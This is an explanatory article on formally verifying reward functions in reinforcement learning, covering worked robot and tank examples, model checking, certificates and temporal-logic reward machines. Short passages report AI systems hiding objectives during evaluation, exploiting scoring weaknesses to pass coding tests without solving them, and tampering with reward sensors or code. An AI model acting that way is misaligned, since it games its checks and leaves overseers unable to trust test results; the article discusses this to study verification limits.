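# Can a reward function be verified to hold a guarantee permanently?

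## Reward functions, trained systems and what a guarantee covers

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each action a machine can take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, training gradually changes the system so that it earns a higher total of these numbers over time. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use the same method to shape the language models behind chatbots. Because training strengthens whatever behavior the function scores highly, a permanent, proven guarantee that the function never rewards a harmful act might seem to remove much of the worry about the finished system.

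A mathematician or a program can prove that a fixed reward function has a given property on a fixed set of states, and that proof holds permanently. By itself, though, the proof does not cover the trained system, the real environment in which that system acts, or the later versions that replace it. Covering those requires further arguments, which depend on additional assumptions.

### A robot, a mug and a sink

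In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) use the example of a robot that has to move a mug without breaking it. A simpler version of this example is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

Say the mug stands on a counter, three places away from the sink. The *state* records where the mug is and whether it is whole. The robot has three *actions*: carry the mug one place along, which always works; rush it straight to the sink, which breaks it one time in ten; or let go. The *transition model* describes how each action changes the state, and with what probability. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of permitted actions and chance events leads to it from the start, so a broken mug is reachable here but a mug on the ceiling is not. The robot's *policy*, such as "always carry" or "rush first", is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

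Suppose the designer sets a reward of 10 for letting go of the mug at the sink and −1 for every other action, so that the robot does not dawdle. If the mug breaks, the run ends and no more rewards follow. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always carries gets a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. A robot that rushes gets a reward of −1 and then has a 90% chance of 10 a step later, for an expected return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. Training aims at the highest expected return, so if it succeeds, the robot rushes and leaves shards on the floor in one run in ten.

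Yet this reward function provably never gives a positive number to an action that might break the mug, because only rushing can break it and rushing always scores −1. The proof holds as long as nobody edits the function. The robot still breaks mugs, because the reward that makes rushing worthwhile comes one step later, for a different action.

The designer can fix this by adding a penalty for a broken mug, applied on the step after the rush. Any penalty above 28 makes carrying the better policy. But that figure depends on the one-in-ten chance of a breakage, which is part of the transition model, not the reward function. If rushing breaks only one mug in twenty, a penalty of 30 is too small, so rushing again has the higher return and mugs keep breaking.

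The formal name for such a set-up is a Markov decision process (Landers and Doryab, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, 2023). It consists of time steps, states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. Most real ones are far too large to write out. Landers and Doryab put the number of states in chess at about 10¹²⁰, and most robots move through a continuous range of states. For problems of that size the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can go through its decisions one by one.

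### Where the numbers come from

The mug robot has a *written* reward, a formula that a person typed in. For a goal like "give a helpful answer" nobody has such a formula, and developers of chatbots therefore often learn the reward from people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. The prompt plays the part of the state and the model's response is the action. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, then learns to give each response a score r, on the assumption that the probability of an annotator's preferring A to B is

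σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A lead of one point thus means a 73% chance that the annotator picks A. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 50 points to every score doesn't change the fit. Proving that a reward model scores harmful responses below zero is therefore meaningless until someone has fixed where zero is.

A program can score some tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training, gives the examples of checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known one and whether code passes its tests. Such a reward takes little compute and is repeatable. It is also a known computation, so people can reason about what training pushes the model toward, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with gaps. Liu and colleagues point out that a checker captures only a narrow kind of quality, and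 that helpfulness and tone have no known correct answer to check against.

Written rewards and checking programs can be treated alike in a proof, since a person can read the code of either. A reward model is much harder to prove anything about because it is a large array of learned numbers with no readable rule.

### Wish, reward, policy, behaviour

A claim that a system has "a safe objective" can be about what people want, the reward function, the policy that training produces, or what happens when that policy runs in the world. These four can easily differ. Rudner and Toner call what people want the *ideal specification* (for example, that the mug is moved on time and nothing is broken), the formula that stands in for it the *design specification*, and the system's observed behaviour the *revealed specification*. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also separates the policy,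 which the agent chooses, from the outcome, which the environment then produces partly by chance. The same paper uses r* for the reward function that would express the designer's preferences and r̂ for the *proxy reward*, which the agent actually optimises.

A guarantee about the wish would have to establish that r̂ agrees with r*. Proof can't get far here, because r* has a symbol but no written definition. Engineers use *validation* to mean checking a written requirement against what people need, and *verification* to mean checking a system against the written requirement. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, follow this usage and regard validation as fundamentally hard. People disagree with one another, and one person's preferences may be incomplete or may change. The *International AI Safety Report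 2026* (2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for a mismatch between the written goal and the intended one.

A guarantee about the reward function is simpler. It requires the number r(s, a) to have a stated property for every reachable state s and every action a. The one-line proof about rushing was of this kind and involved no policy.

A guarantee about a policy need not refer to any reward. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, take a robot with an obstacle straight ahead of it and ask for a proof that the network does not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a stated margin of noise. The proof doesn't require knowing how the network was trained. Nobody can infer the same result from the reward function, because training only approximates the policy that would score best. Maier, Maier and David (2025),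 in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it fails in practice even when the objective is perfectly written. Google DeepMind (2022) describes one such failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system with a correct specification competently pursues the wrong goal.

People ultimately care about a system's behaviour in the world, and a guarantee about that behaviour requires the most to prove. Marzari and colleagues state it as a condition on whole runs, requiring that from every permitted starting state, the system is not in an unsafe state at any time t ≥ 0. Checking each decision separately would not be enough, because small errors can compound into an accident even when the policy is robust at every step. The condition depends on both the policy and the environment, so a proof needs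 a transition model, and most existing methods assume an accurate one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls the mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings a *world model*.

### Proof and testing

Testing checks a system on chosen cases, while a proof covers all cases, even when there are infinitely many. Landers and Doryab use the example of a small part of a neural network that computes 2x + 8y for inputs x and y between 0 and 1. To find out whether the output ever exceeds 10, a tester could try a million pairs of inputs and still have infinitely many left. A proof can rule it out for every pair, because 2x is at most 2 and 8y is at most 8, so their sum is at most 10.

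The *specification* is the precise statement to be proved, in this case that no input between 0 and 1 gives an output above 10. A *verifier* is a program that takes a system and a specification and looks for a proof or a counterexample, meaning a case in which the specification fails. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Many practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. For example, a verifier that tracks only ranges, as in the sum above, cannot show that x − x is always 0. Each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the verifier computes a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks by formal methods, calls this a "don't know" state.

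For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound verifier can approve unsafe systems, while an incomplete one only fails to approve some safe ones. A test suite used as a verifier is unsound. As *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains for computer programs, a program can pass every test and still be wrong. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the same argument about AI systems that may behave differently when tested. A model that hides an objective throughout an evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it, so a clean record cannot establish that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu still consider testing sufficient for showing that a model has some capability or for putting bounds on its bias.

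Proof also has weak points. *Propose, Solve, Verify* describes formal verification as sound with respect to the specification, so the rushing robot would pass any specification that omitted breakages. Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that consists entirely of false properties, some with deliberately well-hidden counterexamples. If a verifier reports a proof of one of these properties, the verifier is probably faulty. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), six general-purpose software verifiers had 15 minutes for each of 912 verification problems about neural-network code. Most runs ended without a verdict, and 131 of the 773 definite verdicts, or about 17%, were wrong.

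Scale is a further obstacle. Casper and colleagues judge that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models. But they list narrower targets for formal proof, such as code that an AI system has written and the measures used to contain the system.

### What "permanently" can mean

A guarantee can be permanent in the sense that it holds at every time step of a run. Landers and Doryab informally describe a safety property as one requiring that nothing bad ever happens. Here "ever" means at any step of one run, however long, with the policy and the environment fixed. The main tool for proving this is the inductive invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A small fixed risk at each step does not guarantee safety over an endless run. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident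 at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one accident is about 63% within 10,000 steps and approaches 100% as the run continues.

People may instead want a guarantee that holds *across every later update of the system*. Developers retrain policies, collect new human comparisons and refit their reward models, and a proof about one set of network weights does not carry over to the next. They can verify each new version from scratch, or try to prove that the update procedure preserves the property, which is a claim about many systems that nobody has built yet. The problem remains even if the reward function never changes. Maier and colleagues point to recommendation systems, whose suggestions change what users do and so change the data for the next round of training. A system can therefore change the environment that its proof assumed.

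Or the guarantee may have to hold *despite physical or software interference with the reward*. Nothing can tamper with the mathematical function r(s, a), but a machine implements it as a program that reads sensors and stores a number in memory. Sensors can fail, and a person or the system itself may be able to alter the program or the number. Training may then receive a number that differs from r(s, a), even though the theorem about r is still true. For example, if a smear on the mug robot's camera makes a broken mug look whole, the program may give a reward of 10 for the broken mug.

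Interference differs from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score from the function exactly as written. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who call this specification gaming, compare it to a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. Actual cases can be hard to classify. Casper and colleagues cite an AI system that looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and used them to pass tests without solving the problems. Whether that counts as exploiting the reward function or interfering with it depends on whether the term covers only the formula or also the whole apparatus that computes it. If it includes the apparatus, a proof has to cover hardware, access rights and everything the system can reach from inside its environment, which can't be verified from the formula alone.

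## Proving a property of a written reward function in every reachable state

A written reward function is a formula or a short program, so a proof about it can start from its text. The text alone is rarely enough, because most reward functions have the desired property in some states and lack it in others, and the proof has to show that the system never reaches the states that lack it. Whoever writes the proof therefore specifies the starting states, the transition model and the property, and then works out which states are reachable. If the exact set is too hard to compute, they can use a larger, simpler set that contains it. The last step is to show that the property holds in every state of the chosen set.

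### Listing the reachable states

A water tank has a level x, which is a whole number and starts at 0. At each step, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 if it is at most 7, and falls by 1 if it is 8 or more. The reward is R(x) = 10 − x, which favours low levels, and the property to prove is that the reward is always at least 1. This property does not hold for all whole numbers, since R(10) = 0. The proof has to cover every possible rise, so it doesn't matter whether a controller or the weather determines the size of each one.

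The direct method is to list the levels the tank can reach. After one step the level can be anything from 0 to 2, after two steps anything up to 4, then up to 6, then up to 8. The fifth step adds 9, because the level can rise by 2 from 7. The sixth adds nothing, because 8 falls to 7 and 9 falls to 8. Once a step adds no new level, no later step can add one, so the tank stays between 0 and 9 in runs of any length. The lowest reward in that range is R(9) = 1, so the property holds.

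The proof holds only for this tank, even if another tank uses the same formula for R. If the level could start at 13, the first reward would be −3. If a step could add 3, the level could go from 7 to 10, where the reward is 0.

### Inductive invariants

A shorter proof uses the statement "x is at most 9" instead of the list. The statement holds at the start, where x is 0. Every step preserves it, because a level of 7 or less rises to at most 9, while 8 and 9 both fall. The statement is therefore an inductive invariant and holds after any number of steps, so R(x) = 10 − x is at least 1 in every reachable state.

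This argument also works when the reachable states can't all be listed. Suppose the level can be any real number, and it rises by any amount up to 2 when it is at most 7 and falls by 1 when it is above 7. The tank now has infinitely many reachable levels, but "x is at most 9" is still inductive for the same reason.

A statement can be true in every reachable state without being inductive. In the whole-number tank, "x is never 12" is true but not inductive, because a level of 13 satisfies it and leads to 12 one step later. The tank never reaches 13, but the statement doesn't exclude it. A state like 13 is usually called a *counterexample to induction*, a term *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) also uses. Adding "and never 13" doesn't help, because 14 leads to 13, 15 leads to 14, and the list of exceptions never ends. The problem can be solved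 by proving a stronger statement, such as "x is at most 11", which is inductive and implies that x is never 12. That statement is still too weak to prove the reward property, since R(11) is −1, but "x is at most 9" is strong enough to prove both.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, describe the same difficulty in a protocol that real systems use to make several computers either all commit a transaction or all abort it. A flag records that some computer has voted no or failed, and one safety requirement is that no computer ever aborts while the flag is off. In a state where the flag is off but a computer has received the signal to abort, the requirement still holds, but the computer can violate it at the next step by aborting. The protocol never enters this state, because the coordinator sends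 that signal only after a no vote or a failure. A proof has to include that fact as an extra condition, which a person or program has to find. According to Cao and colleagues, checking a proposed invariant is comparatively easy, but finding one often takes experts weeks or months.

An algorithm called IC3 automates much of the search. It keeps a sequence of sets called frames. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, defines frame i as a set that contains every state reachable within i steps and possibly others. When a state in the latest frame can lead to a violation, IC3 traces its predecessors backward. If the trace reaches a starting state, the property is false and the trace is a counterexample. Otherwise IC3 adds a condition that excludes the bad state, preferably along with many others like it. For example, "x is at most 11" excludes 13, 14 and every other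 value above 11. When two neighbouring frames become equal, that frame is an inductive invariant.

Language models now help find invariants. Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for the commit protocol and sent back a counterexample after each failure. It failed 44 times before time ran out, although many of its conditions were correct. They then used IC3 to give the model one bad state at a time, and a separate program tested every condition the model suggested. That search took 171 seconds and two calls to the model. The method found invariants for all 29 protocols they tried. The search ran on small instances with a few computers, and a proof system then confirmed that each invariant is inductive for any number of computers.

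### Model checking and state explosion

A *model checker* is a program that does the tank calculation automatically. It takes a transition model and a property, and either confirms that the property holds in every reachable state or returns a run that violates it. Cao and colleagues use two checkers, TLC and Apalache. TLC visits the states one by one. Apalache turns sets of states into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. The formula "x is at most 9" covers ten levels, and one covering ten billion would be about as short.

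We work with formulas because of *state explosion*, which means that the number of states multiplies as a model gains parts. One tank has 10 reachable levels, ten separate tanks have 10¹⁰ combinations of levels, and twenty have 10²⁰. A program that visits a million combinations a second would need just under three hours for ten tanks and about three million years for twenty. If the tanks don't affect one another, the inductive proof hardly grows, because the same argument applies to each tank.

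The number of states grows quickly even in small games. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker modeled a game in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. The model has 15,625 states and about 1.5 million transitions. The state count equals 25³, which is consistent with three objects that can each occupy 25 cells. If so, a third obstacle would raise it to 390,625. The method handles only discrete states and actions, so it can't be applied to a robot arm with continuous joint angles unless the angles are first divided into steps.

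### Sets that are too large, and sets that are too small

When a verifier can't compute the exact set of reachable states, it can compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. Suppose a verifier records only which block of four the tank level is in: 0–3, 4–7, 8–11, 12–15 and so on. From 0–3 the level can rise into 4–7, and from there into 8–11. From 8–11 it falls to between 7 and 10, which adds no new block. This proves that the level always stays between 0 and 11.

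That is enough to prove that x is never 12. Any property that holds throughout the larger set also holds in the reachable part, so the method is sound. For the reward property, however, the set includes 10 and 11, where the reward is 0 and −1, so the verifier reports a possible violation. This is a false alarm, since the tank never reaches either level. A finer approximation removes it. With blocks of two, the level can climb no higher than the block 8–9, and the verifier proves that the reward is at least 1. But using finer blocks means tracking more of them, so every gain in precision brings back some of the state explosion.

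The method is unsound if the set of states leaves out any reachable ones. Gross and Spieker compare two ways of modelling a trained policy in a game about climbing a wall while objects fall. The policy chooses its actions at random, with some more likely than others. Including only the most likely action in each state produced a model with 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0, while including every action the policy could take produced one with 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1.

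A guarantee about a reward function is safest when the proof covers every action the system can physically take, whatever the current policy would do. During training, the system tries actions that the finished policy may never use, and a later policy may visit states that the current one avoids. A proof over all possible actions stays valid through such changes, as long as the transition model is correct. It also takes the most computation, because it can't leave out the states that a fixed policy would never reach.

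### A verified reward for a racing car

In *MOVEMO*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues applied model checking to the reward function of a car in a racing simulator. They wrote the reward as a group of small state machines with 21 states in total, each machine covering a goal such as staying in the middle of the road, keeping to 100 km/h on straights or avoiding damage. They stated the required properties in temporal logic, a notation for claims about whole runs, and gave the machines and properties to the model checker UPPAAL. One property was that the speed reward is negative whenever the car is on a straight and more than 10 km/h off the target speed. When a property failed, UPPAAL produced a counterexample, and they used these counterexamples to find mistakes in their reward functions before any training.

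The proof covers only some of the car's states. Speed and position vary continuously, but Mallozzi and colleagues had the checker try only values at fixed intervals within a range. Values between those points need a further argument, for example that the reward can't change sign between neighbouring points. Also, UPPAAL checked a model of the reward function rather than the program used in training. Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and narrow it by generating the program from the model automatically, but the guarantee then depends on the translation being correct.

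The formulas need to be checked as carefully as the reward function. The speed property is described in words as covering any deviation of more than 10 km/h, but the printed formula applies only when the car is too slow, so a reward function that rewarded the car for driving at 150 km/h would satisfy it. Another property is meant to show that the total reward is positive when the car is central, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target speed. Its printed formula requires the speed error to be below 10 and the car to be more than 10 km/h below the target. If "speed error" means the gap to the target, no state meets both conditions, so the formula is true of every reward function, even one that always returns −100. This may be a misprint, but a model checker would still confirm the formula, and its output would not reveal the problem.

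Mallozzi and colleagues then trained cars on the verified reward and on an existing benchmark reward. On an empty track, the car trained on the verified reward needed about 146 training episodes to complete its 20 laps, compared with 303 under the benchmark, and was in the centre of the road 84% of the time, compared with 61%. With other cars on the track, it still kept to the centre more than under the benchmark, but it was stuck more often (37.2% against 29.7%), even though the verified reward penalises being stuck. Mallozzi and colleagues attribute this result to the difficulty of racing against opponents and expect a better reward function to help.

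### Penalising an accident and preventing it

As in the mug robot example, a penalty that is too small doesn't prevent an accident, even if training succeeds. A proof about the penalty differs from a proof about the best policy, as a second robot example shows.

This robot receives a reward of 10 when it reaches its goal. The discount factor is 0.9, and discounting starts on step 2. A safe route reaches the goal on step 4, so its return is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. A shortcut reaches the goal on step 2, which is worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, but it has a 0.1 chance of knocking over a vase on step 1, with a penalty of c. The shortcut's expected return is 9 − 0.1c, which is higher than 7.29 whenever c is below 17.1.

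Suppose the designer sets c = 10. A one-line proof then shows that the robot always gets a penalty for breaking the vase. The optimal policy still takes the shortcut, for an expected return of 8, and breaks the vase in one run in ten. The proof covers only individual rewards, but the best route also depends on the discount factor. If the designer keeps the rewards the same and raises the discount factor to 0.99, the safe route is worth about 9.70 and the shortcut 9.9 − 0.1c. Any penalty above about 1.97 then makes the safe route optimal, so the optimal policy takes it when c = 10.

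We can also prove properties of optimal behaviour. With c = 20 and the discount factor back at 0.9, we can assign each state an upper limit on the return from there: 7.29 at the start, 8.1, 9 and 10 at the successive points of the safe route, and 10 at the point where the shortcut comes out. These limits hold if, for every action, the expected reward plus 0.9 times the next state's limit does not exceed the current state's limit. The first step of the safe route gives 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, which equals the limit at the start, and the shortcut gives −0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, which is below it. So no policy can get more than 7.29 from the start, and one that begins with the shortcut gets at most 7. An optimal policy therefore leaves the vase alone.

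This list of numbers is a *certificate*, an object that establishes a property and can be checked by anyone without knowing how it was produced. Like an inductive invariant, it lets us establish what happens over whole runs by checking single steps. The certificate depends on the chance of a breakage, as the mug robot's penalty does. If that chance is really 0.05, the shortcut is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the check fails, and the penalty would have to be above 34.2.

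A designer who is unsure of the probability of breakage can prove the result for a range of probabilities. The threshold is 1.71 divided by the probability, so a penalty of 35 works for every probability from 0.05 upward. No finite penalty works for every probability above zero, because the threshold grows without limit as the probability shrinks. A very small risk to the vase may be acceptable, but the guarantee is then only that the robot takes small risks.

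### Tools whose results come with certificates

So far the argument has assumed that the model checker works. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list four reasons it might not: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in the outside software it calls. They propose that the model checker output a certificate with its result, and that a much simpler program check the certificate.

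Their certificates for probabilities work like the numbers for the vase. In one of their examples, an agent in a state s has two actions. One leads to a target state. The other is equally likely to lead to the target, to a dead end or back to s. The certificate assigns 1 to the target, 0 to the dead end and ½ to s. For the second action, the average over the next states is (1 + 0 + ½)/3 = ½, which doesn't exceed the ½ at s. This proves that the agent can keep its probability of ever reaching the target, which could represent an accident, at or below ½.

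Proving that the probability of reaching the target is *at least* some value takes more than a step-by-step check. A dead end that only leads back to itself could be assigned the number 1 and pass the check, because the average over its next states is also 1, even though a run that enters it never reaches the target. For such claims, Chatterjee and colleagues give each state a second number, which bounds the distance to the target, to show that the target can be reached.

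They built this into Storm, the same model checker that Gross and Spieker use, and produced certified results for a standard set of test problems. They also proved the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks human-written proofs line by line), and generated the certificate checker from that proof, so users no longer have to trust Storm. The certificates verify bounds on the probability of reaching a target and on the reward collected along the way, in models with finitely many states. They don't verify that the model resembles the real environment.

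### Proving the code, and what it now costs

The tank proof is about the formula 10 − x, but the program that computes the reward can differ from the formula. If the program stores its result in a single byte, which holds only 0 to 255, then at a level of 11 it wraps around and returns 255 instead of −1, so an overfull tank earns the highest possible reward. The invariant "x is at most 9" rules this out, provided the sensor never reports an 11. To be sure of the program, someone has to verify the code.

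Until recently, such a proof was practical for very few programs. The best-known case is seL4, a *kernel* (the core of an operating system). Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). For CompCert, a verified compiler, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of 8 to 1.

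Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this because their wrong proofs do little harm. A small, trustworthy proof checker rejects them, and the model tries again. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

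Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by running small programs that feed a library random inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned such tests into theorems. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that each theorem concerns one of 239 test programs and states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Claude patched some bugs while writing the proofs, and it failed to prove some of the targets. The proofs do not show that 123 libraries are correct, because they cover only these kinds of failure and only the parts of a library that a test program calls.

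So the effort did drop from 20 person-years to a few weeks, but the two proofs establish different things. The seL4 project proved that its kernel does what a full specification requires and that the specification implies strong security properties. It also carried the proof down to the binary code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A theorem that a program never crashes is much weaker, because a tank program that computed x − 10 instead of 10 − x would never crash but would reward the wrong levels.

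AI has also produced proofs of the more demanding kind. OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, describes two from the same project. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format matches the published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that it follows Python's rules. Tests then compared the interpreter with the standard version of Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining several hundred programs turned out to be known edge cases, so the comparison was useful even with a proof.

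The assumptions about hardware are also becoming more realistic. RISC-V is a comparatively simple design, but most desktop computers and servers use the more complicated x86. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof, produced by AI models and human experts together, that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux.

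A written reward function is usually far smaller than a kernel or a compression library, so the effort of proving a property of it is unlikely to remain the main obstacle for long. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that for software in general, the bottleneck is now writing the specification and choosing the model. For a reward function, this means deciding which states should score badly and writing a specification that includes all of them, such as those where a car drives too fast.

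## Rewards derived from temporal logic specifications

A requirement such as "deliver the parcel and never hit anything" concerns a whole run, but a reward function scores one step at a time. A designer can state the requirement in a formal language and derive the reward from it, instead of writing a reward by hand and then checking it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers first used to specify how programs should behave over time.

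### Formulas about whole runs

A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula combines simple statements about the current state, such as "collision", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time. G p, read "always p", requires p to hold now and at every later step. F p, read "eventually p", requires p to hold now or at some later step. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give examples from standard control exercises. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a goal is F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is F G up. Reversing the operators to G F up would let the pendulum fall as long as it always came up again.

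The delivery requirement becomes

F delivered ∧ G ¬collision.

A single collision permanently violates this formula, but no finite stretch of a run can show that the formula holds, because a collision could still happen later.

Longer formulas work the same way. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives one for an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

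### From a formula to a reward machine

A program can translate any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the events of a run one by one and is always in one of finitely many modes. The automaton for the delivery formula needs three modes and starts in "waiting". The table gives its next mode after each event.

| Current mode | No event | Delivery | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | delivered | crashed |
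| delivered | delivered | delivered | crashed |
| crashed | crashed | crashed | crashed |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton eventually enters "delivered" and stays there forever.

The next step is to join the automaton to the environment. Suppose the robot moves on a grid of 400 cells and its state is the cell it occupies. The cell alone doesn't show whether the robot has made its delivery. Each state in the *product* of the environment and the automaton is therefore a pair of a cell and a mode, which gives 1,200 states. When the robot moves, a *labelling function* identifies which events have occurred, and the automaton changes mode accordingly.

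Rewards can then depend on the mode. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) use the term reward machine for an automaton that supplies a reward function for the current step in each mode. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a two-mode machine for delivering mail to an office. The robot earns nothing in the first mode, and collecting the mail moves the machine to the second. Toro Icarte and Klassen wanted to speed up learning by showing the agent this structure, which most methods hide from it.

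For the delivery formula, a simple choice is a reward of 1 at every step in "delivered" and 0 in the other two modes. This reward depends only on the current pair of cell and mode, so the proof methods for written rewards apply to it. For example, the robot can never receive a nonzero reward after a collision, because the reward in "crashed" is 0 and no event leads out of that mode. This proof uses only the three modes, so it holds in every environment. It assumes the labels are correct, so a faulty sensor, like the mug robot's smeared camera, could make the guarantee fail.

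### Tasks that no reward expresses

Without the automaton's memory, some simple tasks have no suitable reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of its examples amounts to a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms and has to switch the light on in exactly one of them. The two acceptable policies are to switch it on only in the first room or only in the second.

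Suppose some reward makes both policies optimal. The first policy is optimal only if "on" is a best action in the first room and "off" is a best action in the second. The second policy is optimal only if the opposite choices are also best. Both actions are then best in both rooms, so leaving both lights on is optimal too, and no reward makes only the two acceptable policies optimal. If the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite expresses the task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which discusses these results, also reports that a simple construction that adds states can resolve such a counterexample.

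Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and finite environment, or reports that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

Some limits remain even when a reward has memory. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when a designer has several objectives, each with its own reward, a single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of all policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. "First minimise collisions, and only then save time" is not a weighted sum. Any fixed collision penalty ranks some policy that is much faster but very slightly more dangerous above a safer one. The theorem covers any standard environment, including one whose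 states contain an automaton's modes.

This result applies to ranking all policies. A reward that doesn't rank them all correctly can still make the right policy optimal, as the penalty of 20 did for the robot with the vase. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

They prove a similar limit for caution. A designer may prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such preferences by applying a curve to the total return, so that each extra unit counts for less. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other, so no reward function can produce a curved version of another's return.

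Another of their examples is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". It requires that the robot could return, even if it never does. In a known environment, a designer can list every state with no way back and penalise those states. But no single reward expresses the instruction in all environments, so the list may be wrong if someone locks a door. LTL cannot express the instruction in all environments either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a run.

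### Discounting and "always"

Training on a reward machine helps only if the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. With discounted rewards, the two policies can differ even for a formula as simple as G ¬collision.

Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for every step without a collision and nothing from the first collision onward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot can choose between two routes. The first has a 1% chance of a collision on the first step and is safe forever afterwards. The second is safe for 50 steps and then always ends in a collision. The first route satisfies the formula "never collide" with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0. Their expected returns are 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 9.95, so the optimal policy takes the route that always ends in a collision.

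Raising the discount factor to 0.99 corrects the choice, because the returns become 99 and about 39.5. But if the second route is safe for 500 steps instead of 50, its return is about 99.3, which is again the higher of the two. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that the problem is general. They use a small environment with adjustable probabilities, where the goal is to eventually reach a certain state. For every discounted reward machine, some choice of the probabilities makes a policy optimal for the reward but not for the goal. They add that the proof is easy to adapt to "always". The proof also covers any reward that depends on the history, even with unlimited memory.

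The mismatch disappears for this formula if training maximises the long-run average reward instead. A run that stays safe forever averages 1, and a run with a collision at any point averages 0, because its finitely many safe steps don't affect the long-run average. The expected average therefore equals the probability of staying safe forever. However, Alur and colleagues show that for "b happens infinitely often", no single reward machine with average rewards works in every environment.

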